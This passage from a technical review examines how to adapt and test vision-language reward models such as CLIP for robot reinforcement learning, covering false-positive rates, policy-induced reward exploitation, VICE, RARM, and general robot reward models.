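where $\mathbf p_j$ is the vector for patch $j$ and $x_j$ is its horizontal position, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. The result is positive when the patches that match B lie further right than those that match A. On the same cluttered photographs, this readout was 72% to 75% accurate.

They then fine-tuned one base-size CLIP in three ways, each with 256,000 image-caption pairs about relations. One version used LoRA. Another trained all the weights with deliberately wrong captions as extra mismatches. The last trained all the weights on simulator images, with both left-right arrangements of the same objects in each batch. What's Up is the set of clean photographs, and VSR and ViewSpatial are two other spatial benchmarks:

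| Fine-tuning | Sentence score, What's Up | Patch readout, VSR | Patch readout, ViewSpatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 71.2% | 75.5% |
| LoRA | 51.5% | 69.9% | 72.2% |
| Wrong captions | 49.5% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Simulator images | 48.5% | 71.7% | 73.6% |

None of the three moved the sentence score away from chance. The test has 206 left-right items, so the highest and lowest scores differ by about six answers. The patch readout used different benchmarks, but a classifier on VSR's ordinary image embeddings also stayed at about 46% throughout.

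One likely reason encoders confuse left and right, according to Hoehing, Rushe and Ventresque (2023) in *What's left can't be right*, is that captions for the two versions seldom fall in the same batch. An open door is hard to tell from one that is ajar for the same reason. Larger models do not solve this. Among four encoders whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 62.9% to 78.0%, left-right accuracy stayed between 50.0% and 50.5%.

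Hoehing and colleagues therefore put mirrored arrangements of the same two objects in each batch. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou report that this raised left-right accuracy on real photographs from 49% to 56–57%, so fine-tuning can help somewhat. But when they trained small sets of encoders from scratch with an exact mirrored counterpart for every image, average accuracy was only 49.5%. They caution that 2,000 training steps is a modest number, so more supervision might work.

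### Why a robot could still learn "to the right of"

These results seem to conflict with those of Mahmoudieh and colleagues, where a robot trained with the adapted reward learned to place a yellow block to the right of a red one as well as a robot trained with the oracle reward. The best explanation is that their encoder had to work only in one scene with a few coloured blocks. During reinforcement learning, each block's starting position varied by only one block width. Checking whether the yellow block had passed a certain point in the image would often have been enough, without representing "right" in general.

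Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's simulator experiment supports this. The training loss fell to 0.013, so the encoder matched captions to its simulated scenes almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on real photographs. It might have worked as a reward inside the simulator. Mahmoudieh and colleagues succeeded with an encoder trained from scratch, which also suggests that their task needed little of CLIP's general knowledge.

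Memorising one position is probably not the full explanation. The blocks in their captioned images were in random positions, and they used the reward to train policies for 18 tasks, covering left, right and stacking for every ordered pair of three colours. They later tested a combined policy on a blue block, but that policy had learned by copying the earlier ones, so this did not test whether the reward generalised to blue.

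Batches from a single scene may also have helped, since they often contain opposite captions for the same blocks. But the experiments with mirrored counterparts suggest that this isn't enough for varied photographs.

The type of encoder could also have contributed. Mahmoudieh and colleagues used CLIP's ResNet-50 to locate objects and probably to compute the reward. In Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's most controlled test, where only the arrangement of two objects changed, ResNet-50 was the only one of ten encoders whose embedding showed some sign of which object was on which side. Its best accuracy was only about 63%, so most of the ability to distinguish arrangements would still have had to come from fine-tuning.

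### A rule for choosing

One way to narrow the choice is to fit a linear classifier to the frozen embeddings of successes and near misses, then test it on held-out attempts. If the classifier can separate the two, the embedding contains the necessary detail and training a head may be enough. If it can't, the same test can be run on the patch vectors. Success there suggests training LoRA or the top layers, which can change how the encoder pools the patches. When the goal depends only on where two objects are, the patch readout needs no training.

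The right option depends on how many labels are available and how far the reward must generalise. The cut-offs below are a rough judgement, because none of these studies compares all six options on the same reward.

| Labelled data | Same scene, objects and sentence | New objects or wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Dozens of attempts | Threshold if the ranking is right, otherwise a linear head | Threshold only |
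| Hundreds of attempts | Projection head, or LoRA if the embedding lacks the detail | LoRA with the contrastive loss, averaged with the original weights |
| Thousands of attempts | Top layers or whole encoder | Whole encoder with the contrastive loss and small steps, then averaging |

For new objects or wordings, the variety of the data matters more than the number of frames. Ten thousand images of one door cannot show whether the encoder still recognises an open drawer. Some objects and wordings should therefore be held out of training to check for any loss of accuracy and to help choose $\alpha$.

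## Testing the adapted reward

Suppose an adapted encoder correctly classifies 98% of held-out images from the door task. Those images come from attempts already recorded, and a policy trained on the reward will soon produce different ones.

### How training changes the error rate

An encoder might be tested on 1,000 recorded failures. In 980 of them the gripper ends up far from the handle, and the encoder rejects them all. In the other 20 the gripper hovers beside the shut door, and the encoder accepts them all, so its false-positive rate is 2%. If the policy then learns to hover in 60% of its failures, the false-positive rate rises to 60%, although the encoder hasn't changed. This is a policy-induced distribution shift, in which the reward shapes the policy's behaviour and the behaviour determines which images the encoder has to score. Testing on more held-out images from the original recordings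 would only give a more precise estimate of the 2% rate.

The policy can also reach states that no label covers, where training has not constrained the score. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang et al., 2019) points out that a fixed classifier could avoid this problem only if its failure examples covered every state the policy might visit.

The damage can be hard to see because real success may rise at the same time. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a policy trained to open a drawer using Robometer, a general-purpose robot reward model. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the policy also opened the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. Training on the simulator's own success signal raised success without increasing wrong-drawer openings. The problem also appeared with a second reward model and on a physical robot.

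An invented example shows how this can happen even if the reward ranks success highest:

| Outcome | Share of attempts | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Little progress | 60% | 0.1 |
| Wrong drawer | 20% | 0.6 |
| Right drawer | 20% | 0.8 |

The average reward is 0.34. Reinforcement learning tends to make outcomes more common when their reward is above average, so both drawer outcomes become more common and attempts that made little progress become rarer. The wrong-drawer outcome starts to become rarer only once the average passes 0.6, and training may stop before then.

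These scores come from the initial policy's own attempts, so they are available before training. On a stacking task, *CriticHack* used them to predict which of three object arrangements Robometer's errors would affect. Training raised the share of stacks on the wrong object from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement and did not raise it in the other two.

### When successes are rare

When successes are rare, even a small false-positive rate can make most rewards false, as the earlier door example showed. Suppose an early policy succeeds in 10 of 1,000 episodes, and a detector has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. It rewards 9 of the 10 successes and about 50 of the 990 failures, so its precision is about 15%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% leaves about one false reward and raises precision to about 90%.

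In general, with success rate $q$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{rq}{rq+f(1-q)}.$$

The same detector looks much better once the policy is competent:

| Success rate | Precision at 5% false positives | Precision at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 90% |
| 10% | 67% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |

Recall matters much less than the false-positive rate. With 0.1% false positives and a 1% success rate, halving recall to 45% lowers precision only from 90% to 82%. This supports Di Palo and colleagues' preference for a high threshold. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) tested both kinds of error by flipping rewards at random while an agent learned. Performance fell sharply as false positives increased, but missed successes did much less harm. Because random errors do not favour any particular failure, the false rewards probably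 hurt learning by far outnumbering the few real ones.

These rates apply to whole episodes. If a detector checks every frame and one false positive is enough to earn the reward, a false positive rate of 0.1% per frame becomes about 18% over a 200-frame episode, assuming the errors are independent. Errors on neighbouring frames usually occur together, which lowers the episode rate, but it is safer to measure that rate directly.

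Verifying a false-positive rate of 0.1% also requires testing the detector on many failures. If it makes no mistakes on $n$ failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-positive rate is about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 5% therefore takes about 60 failures, while showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Checking precision directly takes less work, because it only requires looking at attempts that earned the reward. If 20 randomly chosen rewarded attempts are all real successes, we can be 95% confident that precision is at least 86%. A precision of 15% would be obvious, since about 17 of the 20 would be failures.

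### A test procedure

1. **Hold out whole scenes, objects and wordings.** Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random split of frames puts near-copies of the training images in the test set. Edited copies of a video should stay in the same split as the original.
2. **Include near misses and count each kind of failure separately.** An average over all failures can hide one kind that the encoder always accepts.
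3. **Score attempts from partly trained policies.** Any kind of failure that scores well above the others is likely to become more common.
4. **Audit a small sample throughout training.** At regular intervals, a person labels about 20 random rewarded attempts and some unrewarded ones, noting how each failure happened. If reward rises but true success doesn't, or one kind of failure becomes more common, training should stop until someone has corrected the reward.

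Test results can change greatly depending on what is held out. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on simulated tasks and tested how accurately it picked the better of two images. New wordings lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. On closing a drawer, which the model had not trained on, accuracy fell from 93% to 51%. Part of that drop comes from the test, because the simulator's correct reward for this task is nearly all-or-nothing. On expert attempts, the rank correlation fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72.

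Near misses matter most when success depends on how the robot does the task. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three robot reward models with people's rankings of real attempts. The models' rankings matched people's on 72% to 77% of pairs of attempts at picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools. In one recording, the rewards from two of the models kept rising while a robot spilled nuts beside a plate.

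A small audit can reveal a serious problem. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, hand-labelled 40 robot attempts and compared the labels with yes-or-no answers from Qwen3-VL, a generative vision-language model. The model accepted 8 of 18 failures and rejected 7 of 22 successes. With only 18 failures, the true false-positive rate could be from about 22% to 69%, but even 22% is far too high when successes are rare. Guo and colleagues then accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and substantially fewer failures passed.

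Singh and colleagues used audits to correct the reward as well as to measure it. At regular intervals, their system asked a person to label the unlabelled image with the highest predicted chance of success, then added that image and its label to the classifier's training data. Choosing the images the classifier was most unsure about worked less well, because a policy exploits confident false positives. Labelling the highest-scoring images is an efficient way to find errors, but these labels can't be used to estimate precision because the images are not a random sample.

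### Adding the policy's own images as failures

VICE, short for variational inverse control with events, corrects the reward without asking a person about new images. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, start with examples of the finished task, then repeat three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
2. Train a classifier to separate the success examples from the policy's states.
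3. Train the policy on a reward derived from the classifier.

If the policy learns to hover beside the shut door, images of hovering enter the next round as failures, and hovering stops paying.

Fu, Singh and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose failure examples came from a random policy. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs, so lower is better:

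| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer through a maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walk on four legs | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Push a cylinder | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

VICE beat even the simulator's true success signal on two tasks, probably because its score also rises as the agent approaches the goal. It needs hundreds or thousands of success examples, which is a serious drawback on a real robot.

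The weakness of VICE is that it also labels the policy's successes as failures. To see the effect, consider an ordinary classifier trained on equal numbers of success examples and policy images. Its ideal output is

$$D(o)=\frac{p_E(o)}{p_E(o)+p_\pi(o)},$$

where $p_E$ and $p_\pi$ are how common image $o$ is among the success examples and the policy's images. An image of hovering never appears among the success examples, so it scores 0. An image of an open door scores close to 1 while the policy seldom succeeds, and falls to 0.5 once the image is equally common in both sets. The ideal classifier therefore still prefers success. VICE's own classifier also includes the policy's action probabilities in its formula, which in theory lets it recover the probability of success when training converges.

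A real classifier has limited examples and can separate the two sets by irrelevant details. If someone photographed all the success examples in the morning, the classifier can give a low score to every door the robot opens in the afternoon. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this problem in a closely related method, where the agent's successes could end up with rewards as low as its failures.

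Singh and colleagues reduced the problem by adding their human labels to VICE. When a person confirmed a success, its image joined the success examples. The robot started with 80 success images per task and received 25 to 75 further labels during training. Each figure is the success rate over 10 trials:

| Task | Fixed classifier | Human labels only | VICE only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
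| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The fixed classifier failed completely, which is strong evidence that initial examples alone may not be enough. The combined method learned to push the mug after about 90 minutes of practice and 25 labels.

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, avoid the false labels by treating the policy's images as an unlabelled mixture. Let $\eta$ be the share of successes in that mixture. If the classifier's average loss for calling an image a failure is $R_u$ on the mixture, $R_s$ on successes and $R_f$ on failures, then

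$$R_u=\eta R_s+(1-\eta)R_f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad (1-\eta)R_f=R_u-\eta R_s.$$

The known success examples provide an estimate of $R_s$, so training can estimate the loss on failures without knowing which attempts failed. Choosing $\eta$ is difficult because the true share of successes rises as the policy improves.

All these corrections could be applied to a contrastive encoder by training a projection head or a small classifier on its frozen embeddings. FuRL already trains heads on new failures and uses the sparse task reward to keep successes out of the failure set. A trained head can correct the reward only if the embeddings distinguish near misses from successes.

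### Withholding reward for weak matches

Another safeguard is to give no reward when the model's match is doubtful. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that compares short video clips. The model takes no text and uses DINOv3, an image encoder trained without captions. Because its contrastive training used ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles, it needs only one successful demonstration of a new task.

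RARM divides the demonstration into overlapping clips $r_1,\dots,r_M$ and finds the one that best matches the robot's latest clip $c_t$. The position of that clip in the demonstration gives the robot's progress. RARM accepts the match only if

$$g(c_t,r_j)\ge \max_k g(r_j,r_k)-0.5,$$

where $g$ is the model's similarity score. The maximum shows how strong a match clip $r_j$ can get within the demonstration itself, so each clip has its own threshold. The robot earns a reward of 1 when an accepted match takes it further than before, and 0 otherwise. Hovering in one place therefore earns nothing more, and a false match that jumps to the end earns only one reward and blocks later ones.

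Yang, Wang and colleagues compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding a shirt. The failure earned half as much reward as the success with the confidence check, and about 1.89 times as much without it. Under four other reward models, the failure earned 0.82 to 0.97 times as much as the success. A single pair of attempts is weak evidence, but policies also learned less well without the check on two simulated tasks. An overly strict check also hurt learning, because it rejected real progress. After 90 practice attempts on the real folding task, the policy trained with RARM succeeded in 25 of 30 trials, compared with 9 for Robometer and 7 for a success-only reward.

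A CLIP-style encoder could use a similar check by comparing camera images with demonstration frames, but the threshold would need to change. A frame's cosine similarity with itself is always 1, so every frame would get the same threshold of 0.5. Images of one scene often have very similar embeddings, so that threshold would probably accept almost everything. Comparing two demonstrations would give more useful thresholds. Even then, a gripper in its final position beside a shut door might match the last frame well enough to pass. Yang, Wang and colleagues also list small changes in contact as a weakness of RARM.

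Xu and Denil instead check for unfamiliar states. They train a second classifier to recognise images like those used to train the reward, and set the reward to 0 when this classifier's output is 0.5 or lower. This check would work with a contrastive encoder because it does not depend on how the reward is calculated. But it could withhold reward from a valid new way of opening the door.

### Training on edited failures

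Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) call the reward model in *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* "OOD-aware" (out-of-distribution-aware). The model learns from successful recordings that an image generator has edited. Some edits show specific failures, such as an empty gripper or the wrong object, and others change only irrelevant details, such as the background. The model has no separate detector for unfamiliar states.

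A frame 90% of the way through a success has a progress score of 0.9. It keeps that score if the background changes, but gets −0.9 if the edit makes the attempt a failure. The model, based on the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, compares two moments and predicts the change in progress. It can also take earlier frames as input. Xu, Jin and colleagues tested the edited failures and the earlier frames separately:

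| Reward model | Three simulated tasks | Real insertions, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72.2% | 46 |
| Edited failures | 80.6% | 50 |
| Earlier frames | 75.1% | 67 |
| Both | 86.8% | 71 |

Edited failures helped more in simulation. Earlier frames helped more on the real robot, where the task required four identical-looking insertions in a row and a single image could not show how many the robot had finished. The task's own success signal gave 85.8% in simulation and 48 insertions on the real robot, but with more training in both cases. The full model's main advantage in simulation was therefore faster training.

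Edited images would suit a contrastive encoder because they can serve as mismatches for the goal sentence. An image generator could draw a shut door behind a gripper in its final position, which cutting or reversing a video cannot do. Xu, Jin and colleagues did not try this, and made only the harmless edits for opening and closing tasks. Using earlier frames would require an additional network, as rewinding does.

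### Measuring confidence

*Rewarding DINO* comes closest to a contrastive encoder with a trained head. It keeps DINOv3 and a separate text encoder frozen and trains a small network to combine their outputs into a score. The training data comes from simulated tasks with hand-written rewards, and the loss trains the network to identify which of two images has the higher reward.

Krack and colleagues turned the difference between two scores into a probability that the first image is better:

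$$P(o_1\text{ better than }o_2)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_1-s_2}{\tau}\right).$$

The researchers fitted $\tau$ to labelled pairs and tested it on other pairs. The predicted probability of a correct ranking differed from the actual share of correct rankings by 4.3 percentage points on average, or 0.1 points with a more flexible curve. The test pairs came from the tasks used in training, so these figures do not show whether the probabilities would be accurate on a new task.

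The same calculation works with CLIP similarities and needs only labelled pairs. Krack and colleagues did not use the probability to withhold reward. Doing so with a fixed reference would only raise the score threshold, since requiring 90% confidence that an image is better than the reference means requiring a score at least $2.2\tau$ above the reference's. A near miss that scores above a real success would still pass whenever the success does.

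## Comparing the cost in labels with zero-shot rewards

A zero-shot reward requires one sentence per task. Adaptation also requires in-domain data, ranging from a few hundred captions to a success signal at every training step. The table lists the main adaptation studies. Percentages are success rates unless marked otherwise, and arrows point from the unadapted encoder's result to the adapted encoder's.

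| Study | Labels | Source of the labels | Gain from adaptation | New objects or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2022) | Captioned images of random arm movements | CLIP saliency maps and geometric rules | Failure on 3 tasks → level with an oracle, but with a different reward formula | Not for the reward |
| DIAL (2022) | 5,600 captions for 2,800 demonstrations | Human annotators | More accurate captions | New instructions, for the policy |
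| Di Palo and colleagues (2023) | About 1,000 image-caption pairs | Simulator program | No policy comparison | No |
| LIV, kitchen (2023) | 250 demonstrations of 5 tasks | Recorded demonstrations | 1.3% → 20.0% | No |
| LIV, Meta-World (2023) | 1 million transitions | Simulator program | 29.7% → 55.2% | No |
| ARP, CoinRun (2023) | 500 demonstrations | Recorded demonstrations | 63.3% → 72.4% of an expert's score | New object: 77.1% → 79.1% |
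| Adapt2Reward (2024) | 1,680 robot videos of 3 tasks, plus human videos | Simulated successes and failures | 69%, against 39% for fine-tuned LIV | 4 new tasks |
| CLIP-RLDrive (2024) | 500 image-caption pairs | The researchers | Not measured | No |
| FuRL (2024) | Success signal over 1 million steps per task | Simulator | 28% → 76%, including better exploration | No |
| ReWiND (2025) | 100 demonstrations of 20 tasks | Recorded demonstrations | LIV's rank correlation: −0.32 → 0.47 | 17 new tasks |
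| Found-RL (2026) | 1.37 million captioned driving steps | Program and automated driver | Not measured | New town, same captions |

Only the LIV, ARP and ReWiND rows compare one encoder before and after adaptation with little else changed.

### Why the counts are not comparable

An image-caption pair has one image and one sentence. A demonstration may also have only one sentence, but a 50-frame recording contains 1,225 pairs of frames in a known order. LIV's 250 kitchen demonstrations therefore contain about 306,000 such pairs, but many are nearly identical, so they are worth far less than 306,000 separate captions.

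Counting transitions has a similar problem. LIV's million Meta-World transitions come from only 50,000 short episodes, and the number of episodes better indicates how varied the data is.

Environment successes are even harder to convert into a number of labels. FuRL reads the success signal at every step, which takes almost no effort in a simulator. On a real robot with 500-step episodes, a million steps would take 2,000 attempts. A person who took ten seconds to judge each attempt would spend more than five hours on a single training run, not counting the time to put the objects back.

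The source of the labels can matter more than their number. A program that captions 1,000 images can caption a million with little extra effort, whereas DIAL's captions took two annotators per recording. The counts also leave out earlier work. Operators had already recorded DIAL's demonstrations, and ReWiND's own model also learned from recordings of other robots.

### Costs per domain, costs per task and access

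Suppose a team needs $D$ labels once for a domain, such as one kitchen, and $T$ more for each task. The total for $n$ tasks is

$$C(n)=D+nT.$$

Captioning a varied set of images mostly adds to $D$. With DIAL's 5,600 captions, a team that only wanted to open one drawer would use 5,600 labels for one task. If the same encoder could judge 500 different instructions, that would be about 11 labels per task.

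Singh and colleagues' real-robot method mostly adds to $T$, at 105 to 155 labels per task. At that rate, its total number of labels passes 5,600, the number of captions, somewhere between the 37th and the 54th task. This comparison favours the captions because it assumes that a caption takes no longer than a yes-or-no label and that the captions give a good enough reward for every task.

A team can also share labels across tasks. *CLIFT* (2026) describes collecting a small set of human preferences between robot attempts and using them to calibrate scores for several tasks. One reward model then learns from all the tasks together, so what it learns about grasping or smooth movement on one task can help on another.

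When $T$ is large, the language description of the task contributes little to the reward. FuRL uses separate heads for each task, so a task number could work almost as well as the sentence. This doesn't matter for a factory robot that inserts the same peg every day, but a household robot that receives a new request every hour would need new labels every hour.

The formula leaves out access to simulator state or a success signal, because a team either has it or doesn't. With simulator state, captions take almost no effort to produce, but adapting the encoder is then mainly worthwhile if the reward will later be computed from real camera images.

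### Whether adaptation gives up the reason for using language

One objection to adaptation is that it gives up the main advantage of a language reward, that a new task needs only a new sentence. If every task needs labels, an image classifier could provide the reward without text. The opposing view is that a small set of labels, collected once, adapts the encoder to the domain, and sentences can then specify many tasks within it.

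The evidence varies with what is new about the instruction. Rewording a familiar task seems to do little harm, as the *Rewarding DINO* results showed.

The results for new tasks are mixed. Fine-tuned LIV improved on tasks absent from its demonstrations, and Adapt2Reward's rewards worked on many tasks missing from its robot videos, although its model had also learned from many videos of people. But Flamingo did only slightly better than chance at detecting success on new tasks, despite its very large training set, and *Rewarding DINO* fell to about chance on closing a drawer.

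There is less evidence about new objects. ARP's small gain on an unfamiliar object was within the variation between runs.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on new tasks. They trained reward models on 1,709 successful demonstrations and 1,929 failures from LIBERO, a simulated robot benchmark, then tested them on LIBERO tasks absent from that data. They measured the rank correlation between the models' final scores and the correct order of successes and failures. The correlation was 0.92 for a model built on the generative model Qwen3-VL, and 0.74 when the failures were left out of its training data. It was −0.14 for an enlarged version of ReWiND's small transformer trained on the same data as the best model.

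A few thousand recordings from one domain can therefore be enough for new tasks in that domain, but the result depends heavily on which model is trained on them. The enlarged transformer may have overfitted, since ReWiND's original model reached 0.82 on new Meta-World tasks. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also trained policies on two of the new LIBERO tasks, and those that used the best reward model needed a quarter to half as much experience as those with only a sparse task reward.

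The objection is therefore strongest against methods such as FuRL that need labels for every task. A labeled set collected once can keep much of the benefit of language if it covers many tasks and includes failures. These results don't show that a CLIP-style encoder would keep as much of that benefit as the generative model did.

### Asking a generative model to compare images

Another option is to replace human labels with a larger model's judgements. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, used Gemini-Pro for six tasks and GPT-4V for a seventh, folding a cloth. They fine-tuned neither model. For each task, a person supplies only a goal sentence, and training repeats three steps:

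1. The policy practises with the current reward and stores the images it sees.
2. The generative model receives random pairs of these images with the goal sentence. It describes how well each image meets the goal, then picks the better one or reports no difference.
3. A small network learns to score images so that its scores agree with those choices. The system then recalculates the rewards for past steps.

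Like FuRL, the method keeps correcting the reward as the policy changes, but it needs no successful attempt and no success signal.

On six of the seven tasks, policies trained on the model's comparisons did at least as well as those trained on comparisons made with the simulator's true reward. Asking the model to score single images from 0 to 1 worked less well on every task. On the drawer task, most of those scores were 0, so the reward network probably learned to always output 0. The comparisons were more accurate when the two images differed more in progress, so near misses are likely to be hard for this method too.

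Wang and colleagues found that unadapted CLIP solved only the cart-and-pole task. Chen and colleagues later succeeded with CLIP on two of the other tasks, straightening a rope and pushing a ball into a goal. This may be partly because they chose the best checkpoint from each run, while Wang and colleagues reported learning curves averaged over five runs.

In the Meta-World tasks, Wang and colleagues also used the simulator to make the robot invisible in the images, so that the gripper's position could not serve as a shortcut. CLIP received the same images and still did poorly, so hiding the arm was not enough to fix its reward. On a real robot, software would have to paint the arm out of each image.

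RL-VLM-F needs no human labels, but $T$ is not zero, because the reward network is trained from scratch on each task and needs new queries to the large model. The model judges which image is better using only the sentence describing the task. The same comparisons could train a projection head on CLIP, which would combine automatic labels with a fast reward.

### Adapting CLIP once for many robots

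Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic-CLIP*, tried to adapt the encoder once for robotics as a whole. They used 309,433 captioned videos (about 7.4 million frames) of people and robots from three public datasets. Software picked out the nouns in each caption and drew a mask around the matching objects in every frame, so the researchers did not have to label the videos by hand.

The encoders came from Alpha-CLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts an object mask along with the image. Nguyen and colleagues froze them and trained an added network that takes two frames and replaces the embedding of the caption's action word. One loss matched videos with captions, and another made the later frame closer to the caption than the earlier frame was.

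In the table, the first row gives success in LIV's simulated kitchen tasks. The others give success at grasping objects with a real robot.

| Test | CLIP | Alpha-CLIP | Robotic-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated kitchen | 1.3% | 12.6% | 13.3% |
| Grasping a single object | 42% | 44% | 53% |
| Grasping in clutter | 40% | 41% | 50% |

In the kitchen, Alpha-CLIP already gave nearly all of the improvement, so the action videos may have added nothing. They seem to have helped more with real grasping. None of these tests used the target robot's own labels.

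Nguyen and colleagues showed the encoder's similarity rising during several example videos, but they did not use it as a reward for reinforcement learning. In that use, the added network could let a policy raise its reward by changing the target text embedding, because the camera frames affect both the text and image embeddings. The masks also add computation at run time, because an object detector has to process each new frame.

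### General robot reward models

In 2026, several groups moved the labelling from the target domain to broad pre-training. A user then supplies a sentence and a video, as with a zero-shot reward, but the model has already been trained on data from many robots.

The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models in *RoboReward* learned from 45,072 videos with progress scores from 1 to 5. Some scores came from people who judged real robot attempts. Successful demonstrations received a 5, and other models wrote altered instructions and assigned lower scores. On new task descriptions, the 8-billion-parameter model's average error fell from 0.89 points to 0.67.

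The 4-billion-parameter model needed examples of failure to improve, which the researchers created by altering instructions and shortening videos. When they trained it without these examples, its error was 1.45, worse than the original model's 1.03. Training on tens of thousands of labels can therefore make a reward less accurate if most of the labels mark successes.

Without target-domain data, the larger model also worked as a reward on a real robot. The researchers started from a policy that had learned from demonstrations and compared three sources of reward in two unfamiliar settings. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a model that Google trained for reasoning about robots. Each figure comes from 20 trials:

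| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |

Robometer's main version was trained on more than a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot, including many failures without progress scores. To use these failures, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained the model to choose the better of two videos. Without target-domain data, Robometer's reward raised a real robot's success rate on one task from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less, compared with 55% for RoboReward's smaller model.

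In-domain data still made a large difference. On RoboFAC, a collection of robot failures and corrections, Robometer's rank correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.80 after fine-tuning on about 11,000 recordings. LoRA reached 0.79 using one GPU. The original Qwen3-VL reached 0.10 after full fine-tuning on the same recordings, so broad pre-training made the in-domain data far more useful. However, most teams could not collect 11,000 recordings for one robot.

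Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, avoided progress labels by using frame order. They took 11 evenly spaced frames from each recording, across 24 data sources, and labelled them from 0 to 1 in order. They then refined a robot policy on new tasks in ManiSkill3, a simulator absent from the training data:

| Reward used for refinement | Success |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
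| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, asked for progress | 54.4% |
| Robometer 4B | 57.4% |
| Large Reward Models, progress | 58.9% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

These differences are small, and each figure comes from a single trained policy. Even the simulator's reward added only 5 points, which left little room for differences between the models. RoboReward was also at a disadvantage because it was trained to score finished episodes but was used here to give a score every 10 steps.

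The gains were larger on real robots. Wu and colleagues collected 60 attempts at each of four tasks and used the progress scores to choose which ones the policy should imitate. Success rose by 12 to 80 percentage points. Scores from the original Qwen3-VL lowered success on two of the tasks, and on opening a drawer it fell from 47% to 18%. Specialised training made the scores more dependable, though the original model did slightly better on pulling a tissue from a box.

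### The position in late 2026

Newer general-purpose models may make even this robot training unnecessary. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *D&A* that a model often reports progress because the instruction biases it toward success. They therefore have it describe the video without telling it which task the robot should perform. In a separate step, the model works out what success would look like and scores the description.

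With Gemini 3 Flash and no robot training data, this method had a rank correlation of 0.67 on 54 new recordings, compared with 0.56 for Robometer and 0.43 for RoboReward. GPT-6 Astra did better than all the specialised models on three benchmarks. In one real-robot experiment, training on the Gemini scores raised the success rate from 10% to 100% in about 90 minutes. Memmel and colleagues list as limitations slow responses, token costs, and details that are hard to put into words, such as exact distances.

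Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, surveyed 114 methods in November 2026 and tested 27 reward models on 1,117 real-robot videos. None of the 27 used plain CLIP similarity, so the results do not rank an adapted CLIP encoder against them. The table shows two measures for four models. The first is the rank correlation between final scores and how much of the task the robot completed. The second is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for detecting moments when progress was lost:

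| Model | Ranking finished attempts | Detecting lost progress |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Robometer 4B | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Large Reward Models, progress | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The best models are good enough to choose between finished attempts, but none reliably lowers its score when the robot undoes its own work. Misplaced objects were especially hard to detect, because the movement looks like progress unless the model compares the destination with the instruction. The models also had no way to indicate that the outcome was not visible on camera.

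Liang, Lin and colleagues link these errors to the training data. A model learns from reversed videos that backward motion is bad, but this does not prepare it for a dropped object, which falls while the video runs forwards. It learns from altered instructions to recognise when a video shows the wrong task, which is easier than noticing one misplaced object. Recordings of real failures in the target domain can supply the missing examples, so broad pre-training reduces the need for in-domain labels but does not eliminate it.

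### Running cost

CLIP's clearest remaining advantage is speed. The similarity reward in *Reward-Zero* took about 5 milliseconds per frame. Wu and colleagues measured about 360 milliseconds for a progress score and 7.1 seconds for a comparison with written reasoning. Their simulated training used about 768,000 steps with a score every 10 steps, which makes 76,800 queries. Answering them one at a time would take:

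| Reward | Time per query | Total |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-style similarity | 5 ms | 6 minutes |
| Large Reward Models, progress | 360 ms | 7.7 hours |
| Large Reward Models, comparison | 7.1 s | 6.3 days |

The hardware differed between the studies, and running queries in parallel would shorten all three totals. Adapting CLIP's existing weights does not change its time per frame, and adding a small projection head increases it very little.

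Speed matters much less when the model scores only finished episodes. The real-robot test in *RoboReward* lasted 6,000 steps per task, with at most 70 steps per episode, so each task could have needed as few as 86 scores. A person can make that many yes-or-no judgements in a few minutes of labelling. The human judge's rewards also produced the better policy on both tasks.
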